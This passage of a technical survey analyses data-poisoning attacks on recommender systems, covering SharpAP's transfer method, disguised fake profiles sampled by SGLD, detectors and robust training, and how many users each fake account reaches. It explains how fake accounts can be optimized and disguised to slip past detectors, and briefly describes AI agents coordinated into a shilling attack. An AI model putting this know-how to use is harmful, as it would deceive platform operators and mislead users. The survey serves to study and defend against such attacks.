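Tang and colleagues also name as a limitation that fake users disguised for one model may not be disguised in another. The fake users built using WRMF did not cluster together in WRMF's latent space, but they looked suspicious in Mult-VAE's. An operator could exploit this by examining accounts with a model the attacker did not use.

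Chen and colleagues' results show even more clearly that an attack can work better on a model it wasn't optimized against. They optimized their attack against a nearest-neighbour recommender. With an attack size of 2 percent on FilmTrust, a set of 35,497 film ratings, HR@20 reached 12.7 percent on that recommender, 22.2 percent on NCF and 25.7 percent on their MF model. On MovieLens-100K, however, the intended victim was the most vulnerable, at 9.1 percent. Mao and colleagues found a difference between victims at a much smaller scale. With a poisoning ratio of 0.05 percent on Amazon data, promotion was 0.03 percent on WRMF and 0.17 percent on Mult-VAE.

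How well an attack transfers depends on how easily the victim model can be influenced and how closely it resembles the surrogate. The hit ratio on the victim may be higher than on the surrogate, and the two may differ widely.

### SharpAP

Xie and colleagues argue that gradient attacks overfit their surrogate. On MovieLens-1M, they tested RevAdv, Tang and colleagues' attack that differentiates through training. It raised HR@10 by 32 percent on WRMF, its surrogate, but by only 16 percent on BPR (Bayesian personalized ranking). BPR is also an MF model, but it trains on pairs of one clicked and one unclicked item and tries to score the clicked item higher.

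Xie and colleagues would like to optimize the fake users against whichever plausible victim resists the attack most. Since they cannot search every possible model, their method, SharpAP, looks for the worst set of parameters close to the trained surrogate:

$$\min_{\tilde R}\;\max_{\|\Delta\|_2\le\epsilon}\;\mathcal{L}_{\text{atk}}\big(\hat R_{\theta^*+\Delta}\big) \quad \text{subject to} \quad \theta^* = \arg\min_{\theta}\; \mathcal{L}_{\text{rec}}\big(R,\tilde R;\,\theta\big).$$

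This method adds a level to the usual two-level problem. After training, a new step adds the change $\Delta$, of size at most $\epsilon$, that most increases the attacker's loss. The attacker chooses the fake data $\tilde R$ that gives the lowest loss after that change.

SharpAP approximates the new step by treating the attack loss as a straight line near $\theta^*$. The worst change then points along the gradient:

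$$\hat\Delta = \epsilon\,\frac{\nabla_\theta \mathcal{L}_{\text{atk}}(\theta^*)}{\|\nabla_\theta \mathcal{L}_{\text{atk}}(\theta^*)\|_2}.$$

Each round of the attack then works as follows:

1. Train the surrogate on the real and fake data.
2. Compute the gradient of the attack loss with respect to the surrogate's parameters.
3. Move the parameters a distance $\epsilon$ in that direction, which makes the attack less successful.
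4. Compute the gradient for the fake data at these shifted parameters.
5. Update the fake data and keep each account's highest-scoring items, up to the cap.

The attacker trains the surrogate again in the next round, so the shift affects only the direction of the update. The shift adds just one backward pass per round and can be combined with any attack that follows a gradient through a surrogate.

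### The bound

Xie and colleagues justify the method with a bound on the attack loss for the victim, whose parameters are $\theta^v$. They assume that the victim is within $\epsilon$ of the surrogate and that the gradient of the attack loss changes by at most $M$ times the distance moved. Then

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{atk}}(\theta^v) \;\le\; \mathcal{L}_{\text{atk}}(\theta^*) + \epsilon\,\|\nabla_\theta \mathcal{L}_{\text{atk}}(\theta^*)\|_2 + \frac{M\epsilon^2}{2}.$$

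The middle term is the most the loss can rise over a distance $\epsilon$ under a linear approximation, and the last term accounts for curvature. An ordinary attack lowers only the first term, whereas SharpAP lowers the sum of the first two.

Suppose one set of fake users gives an attack loss of 1.0 with a gradient of length 8, and another gives a loss of 1.2 with a gradient of length 2. An ordinary attack selects the first set. With $\epsilon = 0.05$, the first two terms of the bound add up to 1.4 for the first set and 1.3 for the second, so SharpAP selects the second.

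### Are other models really nearby?

The bound follows from its assumptions, but the assumption about distance is doubtful. Xie and colleagues reason that different recommenders learn vectors for the same users and items from the same data, so their solutions should lie in a fairly small region.

The rotations that left the Hessian without an inverse are a problem for this argument, because they can move an MF model's parameters a long way without changing any prediction. In the earlier example, the five vectors for Ana and the films A, B, C and T form a single parameter vector of length 4.5, so rotating them by only 0.64 degrees moves that vector by 0.05, the value of $\epsilon$ in the experiments. Training from a different random start can produce any rotation, so even a second copy of the surrogate could easily violate the assumption.

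Changing the assumption to measure distance after the best possible rotation fixes this problem. The attack loss depends only on predictions, so the bound still holds if some rotated copy of the victim is within $\epsilon$ of the surrogate.

Even with this correction, the permitted distance is tiny. The MovieLens-1M experiment has 6,014 real users, 60 fake users and 3,232 films, for a total of 9,306 vectors. If the difference between victim and surrogate is spread evenly, a total distance of 0.05 allows each vector to differ by about 0.0005. Two training runs of the same model would probably differ by more than that.

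BPR's vectors are also likely to have a different scale from WRMF's. WRMF fits clicked items to 1 and the rest to 0, so the gap between their scores is usually at most about 1. BPR passes the gap through a sigmoid, so a 95 percent probability that a user prefers the clicked item requires a gap of 2.9. With the same angles between vectors, the vectors must be about 1.7 times as long. For NCF, the distance is undefined because NeuMF and WRMF have different sets of parameters.

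*Sharpness-Aware Data Poisoning Attack* (2023), which had already applied this kind of local search to poisoning, is more cautious. It aims to make an attack survive the randomness of retraining, and it acknowledges that searching near one trained model does not explicitly cover other architectures. The bound is therefore of little use for predicting how SharpAP affects the victim models Xie and colleagues designed it to attack, and the case for the method depends on its results.

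A simpler explanation for any success is that SharpAP builds in a safety margin. Every real user's loss depends on the target items' vectors, so the gradient is probably largest for those vectors. The shift would then move the targets away from the real users, and the fake users would have to promote them from a slightly worse starting point. That could help against many victims, whether or not their parameters are close to the surrogate's. The margin $\kappa$ in Huang and colleagues' loss has a similar purpose.

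### Results on a BPR victim

The MovieLens-1M experiments use WRMF as the surrogate, with five target films and an attack size of 1 percent. Xie and colleagues added SharpAP to five gradient attacks, including CLeaR, which is meant to spread the model's vectors more evenly so that the targets can reach more users. With BPR and no attack, 2.94 percent of real users had a target in their top 20. The last two columns show the gains over that figure as numbers of real users.

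| Attack | HR@20 alone | HR@20 with SharpAP | Users gained alone | Users gained with SharpAP |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| RevAdv | 0.0333 | 0.0434 | 23 | 84 |
| RAPU | 0.0307 | 0.0421 | 8 | 76 |
| DADA | 0.0344 | 0.0442 | 30 | 89 |
| CLeaR | 0.0327 | 0.0439 | 20 | 87 |
| DDSP | 0.0339 | 0.0448 | 27 | 93 |

With SharpAP, each attack reached about 60 more users, which is well beyond the reported variation of 0.001 to 0.005 in the hit ratios. On BPR, SharpAP improved HR@20 by 30 percent over RevAdv alone. The 48 percent improvement that Xie and colleagues report is relative to no attack. SharpAP multiplied RevAdv's gain on BPR by 3.6 on MovieLens, 2.9 on Gowalla and 2.6 on Amazon-book. It also raised RevAdv's HR@20 on MovieLens against three graph-based victims, from 0.0491 to 0.0642, from 0.0196 to 0.0229 and from 0.0203 to 0.0234.

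In a separate experiment with a graph-based surrogate, the averages for RevAdv with SharpAP on WRMF and BPR match those from the main experiment to four decimal places. This is unlikely to be a coincidence, so one table may contain figures copied from the other. The other four attacks have different values in the two experiments and show the same pattern, so the overall finding does not depend on the repeated figures.

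SharpAP improves attacks on BPR more than attacks on WRMF, where it raised RevAdv's hit ratio by only 0.4 points. Xie and colleagues suggest that BPR's loss is more sensitive to small changes because BPR trains on pairs. But the bound uses the sharpness of the loss at the surrogate, not at the victim, so it cannot explain this difference.

The attacks gain far fewer users for unpopular films. When the targets came from the most popular fifth of the catalogue, RevAdv gained about 51 real users on BPR, and SharpAP gained 177. For targets from the other four-fifths, they gained only 7 and 11 users, respectively. A seller with an obscure product would therefore benefit little from SharpAP's improved transfer at this attack size.

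The distance $\epsilon$ also needs tuning. In a test of values from 0.005 to 0.2, very small values made SharpAP behave like the original attack, and large values weakened SharpAP because the shifted model no longer resembled a working recommender. An attacker who cannot observe the victim would have to choose a value by testing on other models.

Those models could also serve as surrogates. Tang and colleagues suggested optimizing fake users against several models at once, which researchers had already tried in other fields. Training on both WRMF and BPR would account for their differences without assuming that one is close to the other. Xie and colleagues do not compare SharpAP with this approach or test SharpAP on NCF.

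## Disguise, detection and robust training

For an attack to work, many fake users must rate the same target item highly, which few real users do if the item is obscure. The attacker can only make the rest of each profile look ordinary, and filling it with randomly chosen items does this badly. Suppose a tenth of a catalogue's films attract 90 percent of its ratings. About eighteen of every twenty films that a typical real user has rated are then popular, compared with about two of every twenty chosen at random.

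Disguising fake users with realistic star values does not weaken an attack on NeuMF, which does not use those values, but it can weaken an attack on an MF model trained on ratings. Wang and colleagues note that staying hidden prolongs an attack and increases the damage. They divide defenses into filters that remove suspicious data before training and training methods that tolerate it.

### Sampling ordinary-looking ratings

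Li and colleagues expected an operator to notice PGA's uniformly random choice of films. Their disguised variant does not look for the single best attack. It samples fake ratings from a probability distribution that favors ratings that are both useful and ordinary:

$$p(\tilde R) \propto \exp\left(-\sum_{v,i} \frac{(\tilde r_{vi}-\mu_i)^2}{2\sigma_i^2} + \beta\, U(\tilde R)\right).$$

Here $\mu_i$ and $\sigma_i^2$ are the mean and variance of real users' ratings of item $i$, and $U$ is the attacker's utility. The first term is a normal prior, which penalizes ratings far from the item's average. The second term rewards a successful attack, and $\beta$ sets its weight.

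Exact sampling is infeasible because each evaluation of $U$ requires training a recommender. Li and colleagues instead use stochastic gradient Langevin dynamics (SGLD), which samples approximately by adding noise to gradient steps. Each round retrains the recommender and then changes every fake rating by

$$\frac{s}{2}\left(-\frac{\tilde r_{vi}-\mu_i}{\sigma_i^2} + \beta\,\frac{\partial U}{\partial \tilde r_{vi}}\right) + \varepsilon, \qquad \varepsilon \sim \mathcal{N}(0, s),$$

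where $s$ is the step size and PGA's formulas supply the derivative of $U$. Without noise, a rating would settle at $\mu_i + \beta\sigma_i^2\,\partial U/\partial\tilde r_{vi}$. For a film with a mean of 0.4, a variance of 0.24 and a utility gradient of 5, that is 1.12 with $\beta = 0.6$ and 0.52 with $\beta = 0.1$. The noise scatters the accounts around this value, so they do not all look alike.

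Unlike PGA, the attack adjusts ratings for every film and cuts each account down to its $B$ largest ratings (in absolute value) only at the end, so the profile can include the target.

The disguise seems to depend on how the prior treats missing ratings. The printed formulas for the mean and variance divide by the number of all users, not just those who rated the film, so a missing rating counts as 0. If 40 percent of users give a film 4 stars, or 1 on the shifted scale, and nobody else rates it, its mean is 0.4 and its standard deviation is 0.49. If only 0.1 percent of users do so, the mean is 0.001 and the standard deviation is 0.03. The largest values in a random draw therefore nearly all belong to popular films, so the fake users end up rating the films that real users rate. A prior fitted only to the ratings users actually gave would not have this effect.

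When the attack only promotes a target item, PGA's gradient is zero for every filler, so SGLD's fillers come from just the prior and the noise. SGLD then resembles a bandwagon attack, with popular fillers that have no particular connection to the target.

### Why the t-test proves little

Li and colleagues checked the disguise with a paired t-test of the hypothesis that real and fake users rate the same items. The test rejected this hypothesis for PGA (p < 0.05). For SGLD with $\beta = 0.6$, the p-value was above 0.7.

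This is weak evidence that an operator would miss the accounts. Li and colleagues chose $\beta = 0.6$ by looking at this p-value, so they had in effect tuned the attack to pass the test. A high p-value also means only that the test did not detect a difference, and they call the result inconclusive.

A t-test compares averages, and very different profiles can have the same average. Suppose that the films in real users' profiles have about 10,000 ratings each. A fake user who splits their ratings evenly between films with 19,900 ratings and films with 100 has the same average, so a t-test on popularity would not detect the difference. The test also does not use the star values, and it treats the fake users as a group, so it cannot identify which accounts to remove.

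### Detectors built on rating deviations

Fang and colleagues test a stronger detector that computes six features for each account. Here $\bar r_i$ is item $i$'s average rating, $c_i$ is its number of ratings, and $|\Omega_u|$ is the number of items user $u$ has rated.

| Feature | What it measures for user $u$ |
|---|---|
| RDMA | Average of $\lvert r_{ui}-\bar r_i\rvert / c_i$ over the user's ratings |
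| WDA | The same quantity, summed instead of averaged |
| WDMA | Average of $\lvert r_{ui}-\bar r_i\rvert / c_i^2$, which gives obscure items more weight |
| MeanVar | Average squared deviation from the items' mean ratings |
| FMTD | Gap between the average of the user's top ratings and the average of the rest |
| TMF | How far the user's suspicious items match those of other suspicious accounts |

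Dividing by $c_i$ makes unusual ratings of obscure items stand out. If a business has 20 ratings that average 3 stars, the first fake 5-star rating adds about 0.09 to the account's WDA, as much as 18 filler ratings that are each a full star from the average of an item with 200 ratings. But this signal fades as the attack grows. After 346 fake ratings, the business has 366 ratings that average 4.9 stars, and its contribution to each fake user's WDA is about 300 times smaller. An operator could avoid this by computing the averages from older ratings, or could investigate why an obscure business has so many new ones.

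Fang and colleagues feed the features to a support vector machine (SVM), a classifier that looks for the best boundary between two groups of examples. They train a separate SVM for each attack on 800 of its fake users and 800 random real users. This setup favors the defender, because a real operator would rarely have hundreds of labeled accounts from an attack in progress. The 800 fake users are also more than the attack adds to the Yelp data at any attack size they test.

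Even so, the detector misses many fake users. The table shows the S-attack's HR@10 on Yelp before and after the operator removes every flagged account. The last column estimates how many fake users would have had the same effect if none had been removed, based on interpolation between the results without detection.

| Attack size | Fake users | HR@10, no detector | HR@10, with detector | Equivalent undetected fake users |
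|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.3% | 35 | 0.0643 | 0.0242 | 13 |
| 0.5% | 58 | 0.2262 | 0.0474 | 26 |
| 1% | 115 | 0.4415 | 0.1831 | 52 |
| 3% | 346 | 0.5429 | 0.3968 | 103 |
| 5% | 577 | 0.6813 | 0.4501 | 135 |

Detection removes about four-fifths of the hit ratio at an attack size of 0.5 percent but only about a quarter at 3 percent, although the detector seems to eliminate a larger share of the fake users at the larger size. This is because the first hundred accounts produce most of the attack's effect. An attacker who creates 346 accounts and expects to lose two-thirds of them still keeps enough to reach about 4,600 of the 11,534 real users.

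These figures slightly overstate the detector's effectiveness, because it also removes some real users. Even without an attack, removing the flagged accounts lowers the average target's hit ratio from 0.0015 to 0.0010.

In the same experiment, with an attack size of 1 percent on Yelp, PGA reaches a hit ratio of 0.4162 and SGLD 0.4101 when there is no detector. With a detector, PGA falls to 0.1143 and SGLD to 0.1585. SGLD's disguise therefore lowers the hit ratio by less than a percentage point without a detector and raises it by more than four points with one. Fang and colleagues explain that PGA's accounts are the easiest to catch because their filler ratings do not follow real users' behavior.

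### The poison model under detection

The poison model was tested on MovieLens-100K against a detector with two phases. First, an SVM trained on 300 real and 300 fake users picks out suspects. The detector then counts the top ratings that the suspects gave each film. If a film has more than four, the detector treats it as a target and removes only the suspects who gave it the top rating.

The detector catches nearly all fake users from the random attack, the bandwagon attack and PGA, and it removes at most 0.5 percent of real users. Against the poison model, it misses 23 to 38 percent of the fake users and removes about 13 percent of the real ones.

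| Attack size | Poison model, HR@10 without detector | Poison model, HR@10 with detector | Best of the other attacks, with detector |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5% | 0.0034 | 0.0030 | 0.0032 |
| 1% | 0.0046 | 0.0029 | 0.0029 |
| 3% | 0.0100 | 0.0045 | 0.0037 |
| 5% | 0.0151 | 0.0067 | 0.0031 |

When the attack size is 1 percent or less, the poison model no longer outperforms the other attacks, and every attack ends up close to the targets' initial 0.0025. At 5 percent, the poison model still reaches more than twice as many users as any other attack.

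The choice of fillers probably explains why these accounts are hard to detect. A random filler is often an obscure film with a small $c_i$, which inflates the deviation features. The poison model picks films with high predicted scores, which many real users are likely to have rated. Here the more effective profile is also more ordinary, so making the attack effective conflicts less with avoiding detection.

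The false alarms would be a serious problem for an operator. At an attack size of 5 percent, the detector removes about 36 of the 47 fake users along with 122 real ones. At 0.5 percent, it removes about three fake users and 119 real ones. The second phase should clear most of these real users but clears few, probably because the SVM passes it too many suspects. About 133 of the suspects are real users, and a group that large will give many popular films more than four top ratings. The second phase then mistakes those films for targets, and almost every suspect has given at least one of them the top rating. A higher threshold would clear more real users but miss small attacks.

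An attacker could also avoid the second phase. Since NeuMF ignores star values, fake users could give the target an average rating without weakening the attack.

In *Understanding and Improving Adversarial Collaborative Filtering for Robust Recommendation*, Zhang, Cao and colleagues (2024) train GraphRfi, a recommender with a built-in detector, on fake users from the random attack and then test it against optimized attacks. With an MF model on the Gowalla and Yelp data, GraphRfi lowers the hit ratios of the RevAdv and poison model attacks by only 10 to 16 percent, which is within the variation between runs.

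### Watching the item instead of the accounts

Shams and Leith avoid labeled examples by checking what a group of new ratings does to the target item. Let $y_t$ be the item's vector, $A$ the matrix from its least-squares formula, $X$ a matrix whose columns are the new raters' vectors, and $r$ their ratings. If the users' vectors stay fixed, the item moves by

$$\hat y_t - y_t = A^{-1}X\left(I + X^\top A^{-1} X\right)^{-1}\left(r - X^\top y_t\right).$$

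The last factor is the gap between the new ratings and the model's predictions. Real ratings of a well-known item mostly agree with the predictions, so they barely change them. Fake ratings have to disagree, since an attacker has little reason to promote an item that already has high predicted ratings.

The detector groups users into clusters, picks one cluster at random as a reference, and measures the distance between its vector and the item's. If a block of new ratings increases this distance by more than 0.07, the operator leaves the block out of training. The accounts stay open and still receive recommendations.

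Ana's example shows that the choice of reference matters. Her two fake lookalikes move film T from (1.0, 0.5) to about (1.63, 0.81). If the reference is Cara's position, (0.5, 1.5), T's distance from it grows from 1.12 to 1.32 and the detector rejects the ratings. If the reference is Ana's own position, (2, 1), the distance shrinks from 1.12 to 0.42 and the ratings pass. A rule that flagged large moves in either direction, or used several reference clusters, would catch the ratings in both cases. Shams and Leith acknowledge that this choice is crucial and suggest references that adapt over time.

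The tests used two MovieLens datasets and a dense part of the Netflix data, with 50 target items, an attack size of 5 percent and fake users who rated a tenth of the catalogue. When the fake users gave the target 5 stars, the method detected every block from the average attack and from an attack aimed at one cluster. It detected 84 to 100 percent of blocks from the random attack.

Shams and Leith then made the fake users harder to find, by having them give the target 4 stars and choose fillers from the most popular fifth of the catalogue. They compared the results with two older detectors. One uses principal component analysis (PCA) to find groups of accounts that are unusually similar to one another, and the other looks for large errors in the predicted ratings of an item. These are the shares of fake blocks that each method caught on MovieLens-100K:

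| Detector | Average attack | Random attack | Attack on one cluster |
|---|---|---|---|
| Item-vector shift | 86% | 65% | 90% |
| Prediction error | 51% | 19% | 67% |
| PCA | 0% | 0% | 0% |

PCA caught nearly all of the fake users when they drew their fillers from the top 60 percent of films, but using popular fillers was enough by itself to evade it. Item-vector shift detected the disguised attacks better, though catching nearly all of them also meant rejecting about 35 percent of genuine blocks.

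The method also fails when the attack size is below 1 percent. Shams and Leith argue that such attacks are too weak to matter, which may be true for their targets. Their detector needs 20 to 25 genuine ratings from each user cluster before it runs, and a small attack has little effect on an item with that many ratings. But a typical Yelp business has only 20 ratings in total, and 58 fake users are enough to put one on the recommendation lists of 23 percent of real users. For such items, Shams and Leith propose ignoring unsolicited ratings until trusted reviewers or randomly chosen users have supplied enough. That would solve the problem, but most Yelp businesses would have to wait for those ratings before unsolicited ones counted.

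All of these attacks are designed by hand, and each block contains only real or only fake ratings. An operator would see blocks that mix the two, so rejecting a block would also discard real ratings. Mixing would also make the shift smaller, but the tests do not measure by how much.

### Training with perturbed factors

Robust training leaves the fake users in the data and tries to limit their effect. Adversarial training, as used in adversarial personalized ranking (APR), adds a second copy of the training loss, computed after a harmful change to the latent factors:

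$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{rec}}(\theta) + \lambda\,\mathcal{L}_{\text{rec}}(\theta + \Delta), \qquad \Delta = \arg\max_{\|\Delta\|\le\epsilon}\mathcal{L}_{\text{rec}}(\theta+\Delta).$$

SharpAP makes the same kind of worst-case change, but to the attacker's loss.

Suppose a user's vector has length 2 and a film they have watched scores 0.1 higher than the target. Moving the target's vector 0.05 towards the user raises its score by 0.1, and moving the watched film's vector 0.05 away lowers its score by 0.1. The watched film is now 0.1 behind. To keep the second loss low, training has to widen the original lead to more than 0.2, which the target must then overcome. But the loss also includes the fake users' clicks, so training strengthens their apparent preference for the target as well.

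Zhang and colleagues support the method with a theorem about a simplified recommender with one item, which each user either likes or dislikes. They show that, after some ordinary training, one round of adversarial training leaves a lower error than another ordinary round, with or without fake users. Part of this advantage comes from taking a longer training step, not from the perturbation, because the combined loss approaches $1+\lambda$ times the ordinary loss as $\epsilon$ approaches zero. The theorem also does not cover a target item displacing others from a recommendation list, since the simplified recommender has only one item.

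The theorem also limits how large a perturbation can be before the guarantee fails, and the limit is higher for users with longer vectors. Zhang and colleagues found a similar pattern in an MF model trained on Gowalla data, where recommendations for five example users improved as the perturbation grew and then deteriorated sharply past a point that differed between them. Their method, PamaCF, therefore gives each user a personal perturbation size:

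$$\epsilon_u = \rho\,\sigma\!\left(\frac{\|x_u\| - \overline{\|x\|}}{\overline{\|x\|}}\right).$$

Here $\sigma$ is the sigmoid, $\overline{\|x\|}$ is the average length of the user vectors, and the operator chooses $\rho$. With $\rho = 0.9$, a user with a vector of average length gets a perturbation of 0.45. The perturbation is 0.66 for a vector twice as long and 0.34 for one half as long.

The tests use an attack size of 1 percent and five unpopular targets that initially appear in nobody's top 50. The attacker does not know the victim's parameters. The table shows the average HR@50, in percent, for an MF model on Gowalla.

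| Attack | No defense | APR | PamaCF |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random | 0.148 | 0.201 | 0.070 |
| Bandwagon | 0.120 | 0.184 | 0.064 |
| Poison model | 0.201 | 0.034 | 0.021 |
| RevAdv | 0.246 | 0.261 | 0.079 |

PamaCF helps against all four attacks, while APR clearly helps against only one. PamaCF also makes recommendations more accurate when there is no attack, so an operator would have a reason to use it anyway. The share of users' held-out venues that appear in their top 20 recommendations rises from 11.4 to 13.5 percent.

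But the attacks in this test are weak. RevAdv's 299 fake users put a target item on the recommendation lists of about 73 of 29,858 real users, and PamaCF reduces that to about 24. The test shows that PamaCF can contain a weak attack, but not how it would perform against one that reaches a large share of users. The benefit for NeuMF is less certain. PamaCF cuts the bandwagon attack's hit ratio from 0.887 to 0.168 percent, but the drops for RevAdv (0.210 to 0.186 percent) and the poison model (0.047 to 0.032 percent) are within the variation between runs.

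*Toward Robust Recommendation via Real-time Vicinal Defense* (Xu, Wu and Lian, 2023) tests APR and other defenses against much stronger attacks. In these attacks, the attacker knows the data and the model, adds about 3 percent fake users, and promotes five unpopular items. The table shows hit ratios for an MF model, with lists of 50 films on MovieLens-1M and 500 businesses on Yelp.

| Defense | MovieLens-1M, PGA | MovieLens-1M, S-attack | Yelp, PGA | Yelp, S-attack |
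|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.928 | 0.998 | 0.954 | 0.982 |
| APR | 0.453 | 0.462 | 0.982 | 0.569 |
| Trimmed MF | 0.197 | 0.799 | 0.553 | 0.966 |
| Robust MF | 0.214 | 0.166 | 0.499 | 0.516 |
| Fine-tuning on neighbors | **0.004** | **0.002** | **0.148** | **0.170** |

APR halves the hit ratios on MovieLens, but on Yelp it doesn't protect against PGA, and it raises the hit ratio of the average attack from 0.163 to 0.978. Trimmed MF ignores the ratings that the model fits worst, and robust MF uses a training objective that is less sensitive to manipulation. With either method, the target items still appear on many recommendation lists.

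The last row is Xu and colleagues' own method. Before making recommendations to a user, the system briefly retrains the model on the users whose vectors are closest to that user's (12 for MovieLens-1M and 100 for Yelp), then restores the original model for the next user. Xu and colleagues expect few of these neighbors to be fake, so the retraining should undo much of the attack. On Yelp, it increases the time per user from 0.007 to 0.056 seconds. Their theory assumes a convex loss, which MF does not have, so the evidence for the method comes from the experiments.

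The results are impressive, but the test covers only unpopular targets. The extra training might push down any item that a user's neighbors have not rated, including obscure items the user would have liked. Accuracy on MovieLens does not fall, which suggests the side effect is small on average, but accuracy could still have fallen for unpopular items.

### When the attacker knows the defense

All seven attacks in Xu and colleagues' test come from earlier papers, so none was designed to counter the new defense. An attacker who knew about it could build fake users who closely resemble the target users, which would place the fake accounts among the neighbors. An attacker facing APR or PamaCF could also train the surrogate with the same adversarial loss and optimize the fake users against it. The published hit ratios under these defenses are therefore best read as results against attackers who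 have not adapted.

Attackers can also automate the adaptation. *An Efficient and Effective Agentic Group Shilling Attack on Recommender Systems* describes a coordinator that directs a group of AI agents and switches their roles during the attack. It reports that, with the same budget as earlier attacks, this one achieved stronger promotion and did less damage to other recommendations, while representative detectors performed worse against it. Because the attack changes as it runs, a filter trained on earlier fake profiles is poorly suited to detecting it.

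Some newer detectors use more than rating patterns. *SemanticShield* (Li, Zhou and colleagues, 2025) first picks out suspicious users with simple behavioral checks, then has a language model judge whether the titles and descriptions of the items in each profile fit together. The paper reports that the detector works on six types of attack and generalizes to attacks it has not seen. Random fillers should be easy to catch this way because they have no common theme. Fillers matched to one group's tastes, like the poison model's, would probably look more coherent.

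## How much promotion a small share of fake users buys

Published tests of these attacks use different data, list lengths and attack sizes, so their hit ratios are hard to compare. Counting people helps. If $m$ fake users raise the hit ratio from $h_0$ to $h_1$ on a service with $N$ real users, each account has gained

$$\frac{N\,(h_1-h_0)}{m} = \frac{h_1-h_0}{\delta}$$

real users, where $\delta$ is the attack size. On Yelp, the S-attack from Fang and colleagues raises HR@10 from 0.15 to 22.62 percent with 58 accounts. That is 11,534 × 0.2247 = 2,592 more people, or 45 per account. On MovieLens-1M, the poison model from Huang and colleagues raises it from 0.17 to 0.99 percent with 302 accounts. That is 6,040 × 0.0082 = 50 more people, or 0.16 per account, so it takes six accounts to reach one person.

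### The studies side by side

Hit ratios in this table are in percent. "Random profiles" are fake users who rate the target and randomly chosen fillers.

| Study, data and targets | Model | Fake users | Hit ratio before and after | Hit ratio with random profiles | Users gained per account | The same, with random profiles |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fang and colleagues, Yelp | MF | 58 (0.5%) | 0.15 → 22.62 | 16.23 | 45 | 32 |
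| Fang and colleagues, Amazon music | MF | 44 (0.5%) | 0.17 → 15.21 | 9.45 | 30 | 19 |
| Huang and colleagues, MovieLens-100K, unpopular | NeuMF | 47 (5%) | 0 → 2.06 | 0.25 | 0.41 | 0.05 |
| Huang and colleagues, MovieLens-1M, random | NeuMF | 302 (5%) | 0.17 → 0.99 | 0.69 | 0.16 | 0.10 |
| Huang and colleagues, Last.fm, unpopular | NeuMF | 35 (5%) | 0.03 → 1.61 | 1.18 | 0.32 | 0.23 |
| Huang and colleagues, Last.fm, random | NeuMF | 35 (5%) | 0.24 → 2.43 | 2.16 | 0.44 | 0.38 |
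| Xie and colleagues, MovieLens-1M | WRMF | 60 (1%) | 6.14 → 8.08 | 6.20 | 1.9 | 0.06 |
| Xie and colleagues, Gowalla | WRMF | 131 (1%) | 1.19 → 1.63 | 1.17 | 0.44 | none |
| Xie and colleagues, Amazon-book | WRMF | 526 (1%) | 0.162 → 0.211 | 0.163 | 0.05 | 0.002 |
| Tang and colleagues, Gowalla, popular | WRMF | 131 (1%) | 10.14 → 14.05 | – | 3.9 | – |
| Tang and colleagues, Gowalla, popular | NCF | 131 (1%) | 11.77 → 12.54 | – | 0.8 | – |
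| Mao and colleagues, Amazon books | WRMF | 10 (0.1%) | 0 → 1.14 | – | 1.2 | – |

The rows still differ in what counts as a hit. The first six use one target and lists of ten. Xie and colleagues use five targets and lists of 20, and their rows show the strongest attack on each dataset, which always includes SharpAP. Tang and colleagues use five targets and lists of 50. Mao and colleagues use lists of 20 and count hits only among the group of users the attack is aimed at. Fang and colleagues report no plain random attack, so the table substitutes their version of PGA, which also uses random fillers.

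A fake account's effect is easier to judge against the average exposure per real rating. The top-ten lists on MovieLens-100K have 9,430 places in total and the data has 100,000 real ratings, or 0.09 places per rating. By this measure, an optimized account on NeuMF brings the target as much exposure as two to four real ratings. On Yelp, where there are 0.23 places per rating, an account brings as much exposure as about 200 real ratings. In Xie and colleagues' MovieLens data, five average real clicks correspond to 2.7 places in lists of 20, more than the 1.9 from the best fake account. The comparison is crude, because popular items get more than their share of places and obscure ones get almost none.

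### "150 times" and "52.6 times"

Fang and colleagues summarize the Yelp result as reaching 150 times more users, and Huang and colleagues describe the result for unpopular artists on Last.fm as reaching about 52.6 times more. These descriptions make the Yelp attack sound about three times as strong.

The gap is far wider when measured in number of users. The Yelp attack goes from 17 users to 2,609, and the Last.fm attack goes from an average of 0.2 to 11. The Yelp attack therefore gains more than 230 times as many users, and about 140 times as many per fake account.

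The Last.fm multiple is also imprecise, because it divides by a hit ratio of 0.0003, which has only one significant digit. The true ratio could be anywhere from 0.00025 to 0.00035, which would put the multiple between 45 and 63. For unpopular films on MovieLens-100K, the multiple is undefined because the hit ratio before the attack is zero, yet that attack gains more people than the one on Last.fm.

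### Where the curve steepens

Results from a single attack size can also mislead, because the gain per account changes as the attack grows. Each value in the columns for added accounts is the increase in people from the previous row divided by the increase in accounts.

| Attack size | MF on Yelp: hit ratio | Gained per account | Gained per added account | NeuMF on MovieLens-100K, unpopular: hit ratio | Gained per account | Gained per added account |
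|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.3% | 6.43% | 21 | 21 | – | – | – |
| 0.5% | 22.62% | 45 | **81** | 0.07% | 0.13 | 0.13 |
| 1% | 44.15% | 44 | 44 | 0.19% | 0.20 | 0.28 |
| 3% | 54.29% | 18 | 5 | 1.11% | 0.37 | 0.46 |
| 5% | 68.13% | 14 | 7 | 2.06% | 0.41 | 0.47 |

On Yelp, the curve is steepest between 35 and 58 fake accounts, where each new account adds 81 people. After 115 accounts, each adds only five to seven. The curve for the Amazon music data has the same shape, with each new account adding 51 people between attack sizes of 0.3 and 0.5 percent, and eight or nine after 1 percent.

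The cutoff at the end of the list probably causes the steep part. Baumann and Mendler-Dünner (2024) point out in *Algorithmic Collective Action in Recommender Systems* that an item ranked just below the top K gets no recommendations at all. The first fake accounts therefore mostly raise the target to just below the cutoff, and the next few move it into the top K for many users at once. The remaining users are predicted to like ten other items much more, so each of them takes more fake accounts to reach.

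The NeuMF results cover only the beginning of such a curve. For unpopular films, the gain per fake account rises until the attack size is somewhere between 1 and 3 percent, then stays at about 0.5 people. For random artists on Last.fm, each fake account gains roughly 0.4 people at every attack size. Neither curve levels off by 5 percent, so larger attacks would probably keep gaining at a similar rate for a while.

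### What random profiles already achieve

Every fake user in these attacks also rates the target, which promotes it whatever the fillers are. The optimization matters less when random profiles alone achieve more of the gain, and their share ranges from almost none to almost all of it.

| Data, targets and attack size | Random profiles' gain as a share of the optimized gain |
|---|---|
| MF, Yelp, 1% | 94% |
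| NeuMF, Last.fm, random targets, 5% | 88% |
| NeuMF, Last.fm, unpopular targets, 5% | 73% |
| MF, Yelp, 0.5% | 72% |
| NeuMF, MovieLens-1M, random targets, 5% | 63% |
| NeuMF, MovieLens-100K, random targets, 5% | 42% |
| MF, Yelp, 0.3% | 33% |
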